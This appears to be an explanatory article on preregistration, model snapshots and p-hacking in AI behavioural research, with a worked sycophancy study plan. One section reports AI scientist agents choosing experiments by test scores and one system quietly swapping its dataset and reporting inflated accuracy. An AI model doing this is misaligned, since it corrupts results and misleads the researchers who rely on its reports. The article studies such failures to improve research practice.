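# Preregistration and fixed research snapshots in AI interpretability and behavioural research

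## What preregistration and fixed snapshots are

Preregistration means making a dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before anyone has seen the results. A fixed snapshot is an unchanging, identifiable copy of the model, data or results from a study. In research on AI models, the two practices address separate problems with published findings.

Suppose a team reports that a chat model abandons a correct answer more often when the user claims to be a professor. The team may have tried nine wordings of that claim, two models and several definitions of abandoning an answer, then reported only the combination that showed the effect. Readers see one experiment with a strong-looking statistic and cannot tell whether the team chose that test in advance. Or the team may have run exactly the test it planned, but on a model that the paper calls only "GPT-4". If the provider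 has since put a different model behind that name, readers can no longer check the effect on the model the team tested.

If the team had recorded one wording, one model and one scoring rule in a dated plan, a reader could check the paper against it for unreported searching. The plan would not keep the model available, though. A snapshot would do that, or at least identify which model the team used, but even a perfect archive of the model would not show that the team had dropped eight wordings.

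Some researchers now use both preregistration and fixed snapshots. The preprint *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists protocols in a table. Most entries give the date the authors froze the file and the start of its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The authors also recorded the fingerprint of the server session that produced each score in the main results. The table includes protocols that ended in a null or unsupported result, and one that the authors have queued but not run.

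Behavioural researchers study a model much as a psychologist studies a participant, by giving it economic games, cognitive tasks, moral dilemmas or social scenarios and analysing its responses (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Interpretability researchers examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), and try to work out what these represent and how they produce the model's behaviour.

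### The terms

People use "preregistration" loosely. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three key features: researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan in a repository where others can find it before they observe the outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. Studies of models often skip the public posting. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a preprint on networks of language models, "pre-registered" means that the researchers wrote a prediction or decision rule to a file before collecting the data and stored its timestamp and hash in their own project repository. They state that these are local records, not a third-party registry. The hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, but readers have to trust the repository for the date.

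An outside registry removes most of that dependence. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions by language models, registered its plan on OSF, a platform run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, before the second phase of data collection. According to the platform's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's*, nobody can edit or delete an OSF registration. Its owner can withdraw it, but basic metadata remain.

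Researchers also disagree about whether a plan to analyse existing data counts as preregistration. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* accepts preregistration for such data, and even for exploratory work. Under a stricter definition, the term applies only to plans by researchers who can show that they had no access to the data. This is hard to show in research on models, because anyone with an account can generate the data, look at them and write the plan within a day. Vaccaro therefore proposes a template in which researchers attest that data collection has not begun, though she concedes that this is no guarantee.

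Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, also separates recording a prediction from recording an analysis plan. The professor team could predict that the claim of expertise will make the model give way more often, without saying how it will score an answer. It could also fix the scoring and the statistical test without predicting anything. Recording a prediction makes clear which theory is being tested, but only recording the analysis limits how many chances the team has to find an effect that is not there.

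A *registered report* goes further than either. The authors submit the study plan to a journal, peer reviewers assess it before the results exist, and the journal provisionally accepts the paper. Under the rules in the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports*, the journal cannot withdraw that acceptance because of how the results turn out, only for failures of quality control, departures from the protocol or unresolvable problems of clarity or style. More than 300 journals offer the format, according to the same page. A plain preregistration doesn't require anyone to review the plan, and a journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull. The two labels are sometimes swapped. For example, a NeurIPS machine-learning workshop, *The pre-registration experiment*, used "pre-registration" to mean a registered report.

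*Researcher degrees of freedom* are the defensible choices in design, analysis and reporting that can change a result. In the professor study, they include the wording of the claim, the choice of model and how to handle the model's refusals. *P-hacking* means trying different choices until a result looks statistically significant, then reporting only that result. For example, the team might exclude refusals because the effect disappears when they are included.

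An analysis is *confirmatory* if it tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed in advance, and *exploratory* if it looks for new hypotheses. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) describe the same distinction as prediction versus postdiction, and argue that scientists accept it in principle but ignore it in practice. This is partly due to hindsight bias, which makes people sincerely remember having expected a result after they have seen it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the test on the first eligible model released after the plan is confirmatory, and the tests on five later models are exploratory.

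A *failure condition*, which some papers call a falsifier, is a result, stated in advance, that would count against the hypothesis. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a preprint on very small language models, predicted that a certain rate would exceed 50% in all nine cells of a grid of training set-ups, with a separate significance test for each. The prediction would have failed if even one cell had fallen short of significance. A *validity gate* is a check, also stated in advance, that must pass before a result may count as success or failure. The professor team might require that the model answer 90% of the questions correctly when no user objects. If it answers only 60% correctly, it has too few correct answers to give up when a user does object, and the run doesn't count for or against the hypothesis.

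An *amendment* is a dated change to the plan that researchers make before they see the affected results, such as replacing a question that contains a typing error. OSF allows amendments and, according to its *OSF Dictionary*, time-stamps updates and highlights what changed. A *deviation* is a departure from the plan that researchers make after they see the affected results. *IatroBench* lists deviations in a column beside its registered tests. For its first hypothesis, the plan was to average scores within each scenario and leave out empty answers, but the team analysed individual responses and gave empty answers from GPT-5.2 a score of 4. Under the registered rule, reported in the same row, five of six models pass and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). The registration gives readers a reason to ask how empty answers were handled.

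A *model snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, identified by a file hash or a dated version name. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. In Vaccaro's example, a plan should name "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than just "GPT-4". She also asks for the API version and the date of access, because providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. A dated name is therefore weaker evidence of identity than a hash.

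A *checkpoint* is a model's weights saved at one moment in training, for instance after 10,000 steps. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, keep and run. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a preprint that compares the internal representations of language and vision models, uses open-weight families such as Pythia and BLOOMZ, and its repository lists the exact pinned revision of every pretrained model. The project also publishes every preregistered prediction that failed. *Decoding parameters* are the settings that control how a system chooses output text from the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, the system always picks the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures the same prompt can produce different answers. *Retirement* is a provider's withdrawal of a model from use. Researchers can no longer run experiments on a closed model once it is retired.

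### Where the practice came from

Medicine adopted study registration first, initially for a different purpose. A 1997 US law required the National Institutes of Health to set up a public source of information on trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. The resulting registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000. Its *History, Policies, and Laws* describes an intended audience of patients, the public and health-care providers as well as researchers.

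Journals were largely responsible for its use against bias. In September 2004 and May 2005, a committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The main reason, according to the National Library of Medicine, was selective reporting, the practice of publishing some trial results and not others. A 2007 law then required investigators to submit summary results for certain trials and set fines of up to $10,000 a day for non-compliance. Investigators may revise an entry, but the study stays on the site and, as *ClinicalTrials.gov Background* explains, anyone can open the full history of changes to its record.

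Psychologists turned to preregistration because they had doubts about their own literature. The best-known evidence for those doubts is in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015). Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where available and designs meant to have high statistical power (a good chance of detecting a real effect). In the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did (35 of the 97 that had a positive result to repeat). Given the average power of the replications, about 89 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and accurately measured. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

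The 64% of findings that did not replicate are not necessarily false. The Collaboration warned that a replication can fail because of an unnoticed difference in the sample or setting, and far fewer findings replicated in social psychology than in cognitive psychology (25% against 50%). Still, it named publication, selection and reporting biases as a plausible explanation for the gap between the original and replication results. The project's design supports that explanation, because the teams chose the key effect before collecting data, registered their protocols publicly and reported every result. The project was therefore a large exercise in preregistration as well as an argument for it, and psychologists were already preregistering studies before 2015. Vaccaro counts more than 100,000 public registrations on OSF today. The platform is now focusing more on registration. According to the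 University of Manchester's *OSF changes*, researchers will be unable to create new project workspaces there from 16 November 2026, but registrations will continue.

### What machine learning already had

Machine-learning researchers have good defences of their own against self-deception, mainly the held-out test set. They tune a system on one part of their data and measure it on another, so that a system which has merely adapted to the tuning data scores badly. Many also publish their code. In an undated column that cites nothing later than 2019, Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reported that 18 of the 20 top-ranked AI journals encouraged authors to share code and data, but none of the 20 accepted registered reports. He also found that all the large AI conferences had introduced reproducibility checklists or guidelines.

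Vaccaro argues that the test set, the strongest of these defences, often has no counterpart in a behavioural experiment. In the professor study, the team writes the prompts for the experiment, and the model's answers are the result. The team has no larger pool of labelled examples from which to hold some out, and there is no standard protocol for how a user should claim expertise. If the team rewrites the prompt after seeing the answers, it has tuned on its only data.

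Often the material can't be divided, but when it can, researchers can use both safeguards. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a preprint on what language models say about themselves, has a development split and a test split. The researchers chose every method using the development split, wrote down the direction and permitted range of each headline claim, and only then scored the test split, once. Nine of the thirteen outcomes came out exactly as specified. The other four arguably best show the procedure's value, because without it the researchers could have quietly adjusted the ranges to fit the results.

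### Reproducing a result and believing it

Shared code can show that a result is reproducible, but not that it is credible. Vaccaro distinguishes *reproducibility*, whether someone else can run the same pipeline and get the same result, from *credibility*, whether the result reflects a robust phenomenon or a set-up that the researchers adjusted until it produced the result. If the professor team publishes its final prompt, its scoring script and a snapshot of the model, anyone can regenerate its figures, even if the team tried nine prompts and only that one worked.

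The terms are easy to confuse because the Open Science Collaboration used "reproducibility" to mean obtaining a finding again with new participants and new data. Most of the confusion goes away if "reproduce" means re-running the same pipeline and "replicate" means repeating the study on new data.

To test whether a finding is robust, researchers have to change things that should not matter, such as the wording, the model or the temperature, and see whether the effect persists. These tests can also mislead if researchers choose which variations to report. Vaccaro recommends listing every variant beforehand and reporting them all, arguing that three models named in advance and all reported are far better evidence than three picked from six because they worked.

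Preregistration alone does not make a finding robust. A team that registers one prompt and one model and finds the predicted effect has learned only about that prompt and model, and Vaccaro accepts this limitation. She proposes registering the whole set of prompts, models and settings, together with the rule for combining their results. This adds little work when each extra run takes seconds, which is the main way in which models are easier to study than people.

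## How unreported choices can produce a finding about a model

Suppose the professor team has 100 questions that a chat model answers correctly. The team disputes each answer in two separate conversations, once posing as an ordinary user and once as a professor, and counts how often the model concedes. To turn those counts into a finding, the team has to make at least eight decisions, most of which have no standard answer.

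### One experiment, choice by choice

The team first picks a model. Trying another takes minutes, so the team can easily try five and report only the one that defers most to professors. Then the team writes the prompt. "I'm a professor of chemistry and that's wrong" and "I teach this subject and I'm not sure that's right" are both fair versions of the claim, but they differ in bluntness as well as expertise.

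One answer per question may be enough at temperature zero, but at a higher temperature the team has to decide how many to collect, and it can stop at five or go on to twenty depending on how the result looks. Some requests will time out or come back empty. The team can resend these, but it needs a limit on retries and a rule for whether to retry garbled answers too.

How a team counts refusals can decide the result on its own. Suppose the model gives way to the ordinary user 20 times, keeps its answer 78 times and refuses to continue twice. With the professor, it gives way 24 times, keeps its answer 56 times and refuses 20 times. If the team counts a refusal as keeping the answer, the rates of giving way are 20% and 24%, and a standard test for two proportions gives p = 0.49. If it leaves refusals out, the rates are 20% and 30% (p = 0.14). If it counts a refusal as giving way, because the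 model has stopped defending the correct answer, the rates are 22% and 44% (p = 0.001). Only the third rule gives a statistically significant difference, though a reviewer could accept any of them.

The team also needs a rule for turning text into scores. A script that looks for a changed answer would count "You make a good point, though I'd still say 1912" as holding firm, but a second model grading the reply might label it deference. The team could then measure the outcome by counting changed answers, or by counting how many objections the model withstands before it changes its answer. For the statistical test, the team can pair the two conversations about each question or treat them as separate groups. If it collected twenty answers per question, it can average them first or treat all 2,000 answers in each condition as independent observations, which will usually make the p-value much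 smaller than it should be.

With only two options at each of these eight steps, the team would have 256 versions of the study. Vaccaro's catalogue of researcher degrees of freedom is longer, with 31 entries under seven headings. Many of the extra entries concern agents, which are models that act over several steps and use tools. A researcher can switch an agent's memory on or off, change its tools, add agents or give one condition a higher limit on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The catalogue also covers the choice of worked examples and retrieved documents in the prompt, and reporting practices such as leaving out a pilot study.

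A team can make this mistake even if it computes only one p-value. If it sees 20 refusals in the professor condition and only then decides how to count them, its choice of analysis depends partly on the data. Vaccaro calls this the garden of forking paths, a name from the statisticians Gelman and Loken.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect, and so a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the team runs k independent tests and there is no effect in any of them, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

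1 − 0.95^k

When there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of several independent tests gives p < 0.05 is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A team that reports only the significant test will still write "p < 0.05" beside it, even though the chance of getting a false positive was well above 5%.

The formula overstates the risk when the tests are positively correlated, as they usually are when they share data. If two parsing rules agree on 98 answers out of 100, the second test will nearly always give the same result as the first, so it adds little risk of a fluke. Twenty identical tests have the same 5% risk as one. If the twenty formed five independent groups of four identical tests, the risk would be 23%, the same as for five independent tests. Tests that differ only in their exclusion rule or statistical method reuse the same answers, so their results tend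 to be strongly correlated. New prompts and new models produce new answers, so their results are closer to independent, though they still use the same questions.

The formula also assumes that there is no effect anywhere, which may not hold for models. One wording may really make one model back down more often, perhaps because that wording is ruder. A team that searches through wordings will find the effect, and it will appear again in repeat runs because it is real. The team would be wrong to present it as a result about professors, or about chat models in general, and collecting more answers with the same prompt won't reveal that mistake.

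### One question asked 2,430 ways

Vaccaro ran many versions of one experiment to see how much the answers could differ. She chose to test for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their next estimate towards a number they have just seen. Psychologists have replicated the effect many times in humans, so researchers have good reason to look for it in models.

She used nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama). The system prompt gave the model a human-like persona, offered an incentive or was absent. The anchor was at a high, medium or low distance, and the prompt presented it as a comparison, embedded it or mentioned it incidentally. She asked five estimation questions and analysed the answers with and without outliers. Every combination of these choices gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, or complete versions of the experiment.

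For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index. Zero means that the anchor had no effect, a positive value means that the estimate moved towards the anchor, and a negative value means that it moved away. Human studies typically give values of 0.3 to 0.6. The models' values ran from below zero to above 1.0. By selecting which results to include, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. The selection could even pass for a robustness check if a paper reported consistent anchoring in three models from three different families without mentioning that most of the other analyses produced a different result.

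Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models anchor. The range alone couldn't settle that question, because some of the factors are more than arbitrary choices. A number mentioned in passing may have less influence than one the model has to compare with its estimate, so part of the spread could reflect how anchoring works. Noise would also put the highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates far apart, even if the true effect were the same throughout. But a researcher who chooses which estimate to report can exploit noise just as well as real variation.

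### When a model does the scoring

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers often use another model to score them. They must then also choose the scoring model's version, prompt and temperature. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They studied texts such as tweets, news articles and party manifestos rather than model outputs, but the scoring problem is the same.

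They took 37 labelling tasks from published social-science studies and had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with reference labels, which came from human annotators where no objective answer existed, and others with labels from the models. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the reference conclusion on whether there was a significant effect or on its direction.

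| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions overall | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The false-positive column covers hypotheses for which the reference labels showed no significant effect, and the next two columns cover the rest. The overall figure weights the two groups equally. GPT-4o did much better overall than the smallest Llama model, but only because it missed or reversed fewer real effects. Both models had a false-positive rate of 26%, about five times the rate expected with a 5% significance threshold.

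Random labels produced far fewer false positives, because random errors fall equally on both groups of texts, whereas a model's errors may fall more heavily on one. If a scoring model tended to label any mention of tax as right-wing, it would find a difference between two parties that differed only in how much they discussed tax. The statistical test cannot detect this because it assumes the labels are correct. Baumann and colleagues distinguish "LLM hacking" from p-hacking because the choice of model or prompt changes the data before any analysis begins. They also found that high labelling accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In some cases from one task, half the conclusions were wrong even though the labels scored 93% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy.

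All these error rates apply to a team that picks one reasonable configuration at random. A team that searches for a configuration that gives the result it wants can reach wrong conclusions much more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination hid the effect in 98.1% of them and reversed it in 68.3%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a search could still produce a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no effect.

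This last figure is well below what independent errors would produce. Seven models with five prompts each give 35 configurations, and these models had an average false-positive rate of about 27%, so at least one false positive would be almost certain if their errors were independent. The lower figure is what one would expect if the errors were correlated, with the models often making the same mistakes on the same texts.

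"Wrong" here means disagreeing with a reference result that is itself an estimate. A model-based p-value of 0.04 counts as an error if the reference p-value is 0.06, although the two hardly differ. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 70% as the reference p-value approached 0.05, but errors remained common far from that threshold, so borderline cases don't explain all of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though the flat false-positive column is a reason not to assume so.

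### Research agents that search on their own

AI scientist systems use language models to propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data.

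In the main test, the researchers examined how each system chooses which experiment to develop or report. They collected sets of five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. Test data are meant only for the final measurement, so a sound selection process would have kept choosing the same candidate.

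Both systems chose differently after the test scores were reversed. Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%. The candidate with the worst training and validation scores now had the best test score, and The AI Scientist v2 picked it in 49% of trials, having never picked it before. The developers of both systems had given the component that ranks experiments access to the test scores, and it favoured high ones, although no one had instructed the systems to look for flattering results.

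Luo and colleagues also looked for selective reporting of metrics and found no evidence that it was deliberate. When the task description listed one accuracy measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the researchers had added errors that made it the lower of the two. But they found undisclosed changes to the data. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported 100% test accuracy where deliberate errors in the labels should have limited it to 80% or 70%. It had swapped the supplied dataset for a smaller or synthetic one, and the finished paper did not always mention this.

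Such a search is hard to detect from the finished paper alone. When the researchers gave another language model only the papers, it detected 32% of the cases of selection on test results. When they also gave it the logs and code, it detected 67%, and its false alarm rate hardly changed, from 25% to 27%.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* cites this study, along with one by Asher and colleagues (2026), to support the claim that AI scientist systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. The experiments by Luo and colleagues are better evidence that p-hacking happens without human direction than that it happens frequently. They show that two systems from 2025 will select on test scores when those scores conflict with the others, but the researchers created that conflict by hand, so the percentages don't measure how often the systems p-hack in ordinary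 use.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps an agent takes when it tests a hypothesis on existing data: choosing methods, and reaching a verdict by applying a decision rule that turns estimates into a claim. The researchers ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on one hypothesis about immigration and social policy. The paper's subtitle describes the agents as "Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent, Interpretively Vulnerable". If that holds more widely, a plan that fixes the regression but not the rule for interpreting its estimates leaves the more vulnerable step unconstrained.

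Researchers can test that step by changing something that should not affect the answer, such as a hint about which result the user hopes for. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) defines integrity as the stability of a model's conclusions under such changes, and distinguishes it from the ability to reach the right conclusion.

### If a run costs a dollar

Some economists see little point in preregistering cheap experiments. Horton and colleagues, whose 2023 paper proposed using language models as simulated economic agents, argue that preregistration works for traditional experiments because those are expensive. A team that has paid 400 participants will not recruit another 400 for every new wording, so registering a plan is a real commitment. If a run costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" (quoted by Vaccaro).

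This argument has some merit. A sceptical reader can try ten other prompts for ten dollars, which is rarely possible with a study of people. The team can also try many versions first, then register the one that worked and run it again. The plan would predate the registered run, but that run would test little because the team would already know what to expect.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense used to limit how far a team could search and now a plan has to set that limit. She points to systematic reviews, in which researchers gather and analyse the published studies on a question. Reanalysing old studies costs almost nothing, yet registering the plan for a review, in a registry such as PROSPERO, is now widely endorsed because researchers have so much freedom in choosing studies and outcomes. She also doubts that readers will do the checking.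 Reviewers have deadlines and the cost of many runs adds up, whereas the original team already knows what it tried.

This reply argues convincingly that some restraint is needed, but less convincingly that ordinary preregistration provides it, because a team can still search before it registers. Vaccaro would require teams to disclose their pilot work, which helps with honest researchers and makes lying riskier for dishonest ones. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* goes further and has the team commit to a model that has not been released yet.

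Horton's premise that runs are cheap also supports a rival remedy, which is to run every version of the study and report all the results. In a *specification curve*, researchers plot the estimates from all the versions in order of size and show which choices produced each one. Psychologists developed this and the related *multiverse analysis* for studies of people, where the versions are mostly different analyses of one dataset. With a model, researchers can also collect new data for every version, as Vaccaro did for anchoring. If the professor team published the results of all 256 versions of its study, readers could see whether the effect depended on counting refusals as giving way.

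The team still decides which versions belong on the curve. If it sees that blunt wordings produce an effect and adds six more of them, most of the curve will show an effect. Fixing the list in advance prevents this, but then the team must also preregister the curve. Readers also need a rule for combining the 256 estimates into a conclusion. The share that are significant is not a p-value, because the versions are correlated, and a simple average gives a poor parsing rule as much weight as a good one. Vaccaro might register a pooled statistical model or a worst-case summary, and these can disagree. An effect that appears in 240 versions and vanishes in 16 may pass the first and fail the second, and someone has to decide which matters for the claim.

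Preregistering a single version avoids the problem of combining estimates, but it tests only that version and does not correct a faulty instrument. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, the 31% error rate for GPT-4o is an average over reasonable prompts with no searching, so a team that registered one of those prompts in good faith would face about the same risk. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every configuration and reporting all the results. This makes deliberate selection harder, but if the scoring models share a bias, every version will give the same wrong answer.

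The team needs labels from a source other than the models to catch that kind of error. Baumann and colleagues found that the false positive rate was around 10% when researchers used 100 human labels alone, and 30–40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections for the combined labels brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points.

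## Writing the plan for a behavioural experiment

A plan for a behavioural experiment should let someone outside the team run the study and reach the verdict without asking the team anything. Vaccaro's template lists what researchers need to decide in advance when the participant is a model. The example below fills in the template for a hypothetical study with invented results.

A team wants to know whether a chat model changes a correct answer more often when the user states a wrong opinion. The team asks the model multiple-choice questions, keeps the ones it answers correctly, and replies to each answer in two separate conversations. In the control condition the user writes, "Are you sure? Please answer again." In the opinion condition the user writes, "Are you sure? I think it's C. Please answer again," where C is wrong.

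The team needs the control because models often change their answers when a user merely questions them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Without the control, the team would attribute all of those changes to the opinion.

| Field | Vague entry | Entry in the constructed plan |
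|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "User opinions affect answers" | The model changes correct answers more often in the opinion condition than in the control condition |
| Model | "GPT-4" | One dated version name, with the API version and access dates |
| Prompts | "The user disagrees" | Full text of every message, and the wrong option for each question |
| Decoding parameters | "Default settings" | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, at most 500 tokens, one answer per question in each condition |
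| Sample | "A large set of questions" | 300 questions drawn at random from a named bank, after screening |
| Valid outputs and exclusions | "We will remove unusable answers" | One letter from A to D; one rerun if it is missing, then count the answer as unchanged; no verdict if over 5% are invalid in either condition |
| Judge model | "An LLM will score the answers" | None; a script reads the letter |
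| Primary outcome | "Sycophancy" | Share of questions on which the second answer is a wrong letter |
| Test and decision rule | "We will test for significance" | 95% confidence interval for the paired difference, and three verdicts defined below |
| Pilot history | "We piloted the prompts" | Every wording and model tried, with results; no pilot question reused |
| Exploratory analyses | "Further analyses as appropriate" | Differences between subjects; how often the model adopts the user's option |

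### Hypothesis and outcome

Stating the direction of the expected effect stops the team from presenting whatever happened as its prediction. If the team predicts only that opinions "affect" answers, a fall in how often answers change would confirm the prediction as well as a rise.

The hypothesis also has to name the kind of pressure the user puts on the model. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, but different tests of it can give different results. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared tests in which users state an opinion with tests in which users dispute the model's answer, and found that the two produced almost unrelated rankings of models. A team that had registered only "sycophancy" could run both tests and report only the one that supported its hypothesis.

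Fixing one primary outcome prevents the team from choosing later whether to count every changed answer or only switches to the user's option. The team also needs to know what its outcome can't show. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model changes its answers depends both on how much the user influences it and on how firmly it held those answers to begin with. This is less of a problem when the team compares two conditions on the same questions and the same model. If it compared two models, one might change fewer answers because it was surer of them to begin with.

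Listing the exploratory analyses keeps the team from presenting a chance result in one subgroup as the main finding. If the effect is large in chemistry and absent in eleven other subjects, the team can report that as something to test next.

### What the model receives

Naming the exact model version stops the team from moving to another one after a disappointing result. Giving the full text of the prompts prevents unreported rewording. That text has to include the system message, any worked examples and, in this study, the wrong options. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives no sycophancy rate for one set of open-ended questions because a program generated the wrong answers and another model filtered them, so the number of usable questions depended partly on how well that procedure worked.

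The decoding parameters matter for the same reason, because a team could try several temperatures and keep one. Top-p, another decoding parameter, restricts sampling to the most likely words, and a value of 1.0 removes the restriction. Vaccaro also asks researchers to fix token limits, timeouts and retries in advance, because extra room to reason in one condition could by itself produce a difference between conditions.

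*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Its average score at temperature 1 is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets a question right whenever its chance of answering correctly is above one half, and it scores 75%. The team's measurement would be less noisy, but it would measure a different behaviour from the model's behaviour at temperature 1.

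### Which questions and answers count

The team should count only questions whose answers the model knows, or it will mistake guessing for sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly and does so again with the options swapped. The constructed plan applies the same test.

Sampling at random from the questions that pass also prevents a team from raising or lowering its result by choosing harder or easier questions while leaving the prompt unchanged. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions near the model's point of indecision than on questions it answered with certainty.

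The plan also needs a rule for outputs that the script can't read. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* reran each invalid output once with identical settings, excluded it if it failed again, and discarded a model's results if more than half its outputs were invalid. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced no usable results on either task. Without a rule, the researchers could have kept adjusting the prompt until that model produced usable results.

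The constructed plan counts an unreadable answer as unchanged because excluding it would remove different questions from the two conditions. Counting it as unchanged could hide an effect if the opinion made the model refuse often, so the plan also has the 5% limit.

A team that allowed free-text answers might need a judge model to score them. Vaccaro asks researchers to fix the judge's version and prompt, and to say what they will do if it refuses or if judges disagree. This keeps them from trying different judges until they get the scores they want. The checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds written rules for borderline cases, as well as items with known labels that can show whether the judge's scoring has drifted.

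### How many questions

The sample size blocks two abuses: stopping as soon as the result is significant, and continuing until it is. To choose it, the team states the smallest effect that it wants to be able to detect. Here, that is a rise from 20% of answers changed to 30%. For two separate groups of questions, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

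where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The first z is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

independent questions per condition. A rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The team has to guess the control rate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites studies in which chat models dropped a correct answer on 10–80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. If the control rate were 45%, the team would need about 390 questions to detect a ten-point rise. Libraries such as *evalci* (2026) can do this calculation once the team has chosen a control rate.

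The constructed team uses every question in both conditions, so it needs 290 questions rather than 580, and it rounds up to 300. Pairing usually reduces the number further, because an answer that is easy to change is likely to change in both conditions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two outcomes, about 150 questions would be enough. Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, and the arithmetic is the same for two conditions.

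The word "independent" rules out an obvious shortcut. The team could ask 15 questions and collect 20 answers to each, which also makes 300. But if the model barely knows one of the answers, most of its 20 attempts may change together, and the team has still learned about only 15 questions. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

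design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 300 answers carry about as much information as 29 independent ones.

The mistake is easy to find in published work. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, the statistical tests treat 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. The researchers disclose that responses to the same prompt were correlated (0.171), which reduces the effective sample to about 1,716 and makes their confidence intervals roughly 2.3 times too narrow. When they reanalysed the data by prompt, the main effects kept their direction.

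Paraphrases and translations of a question are not independent of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all its generations as one unit, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers in one test to 75 units.

Repeated answers do still reduce the noise in each question's score. Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons shows how much:

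n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

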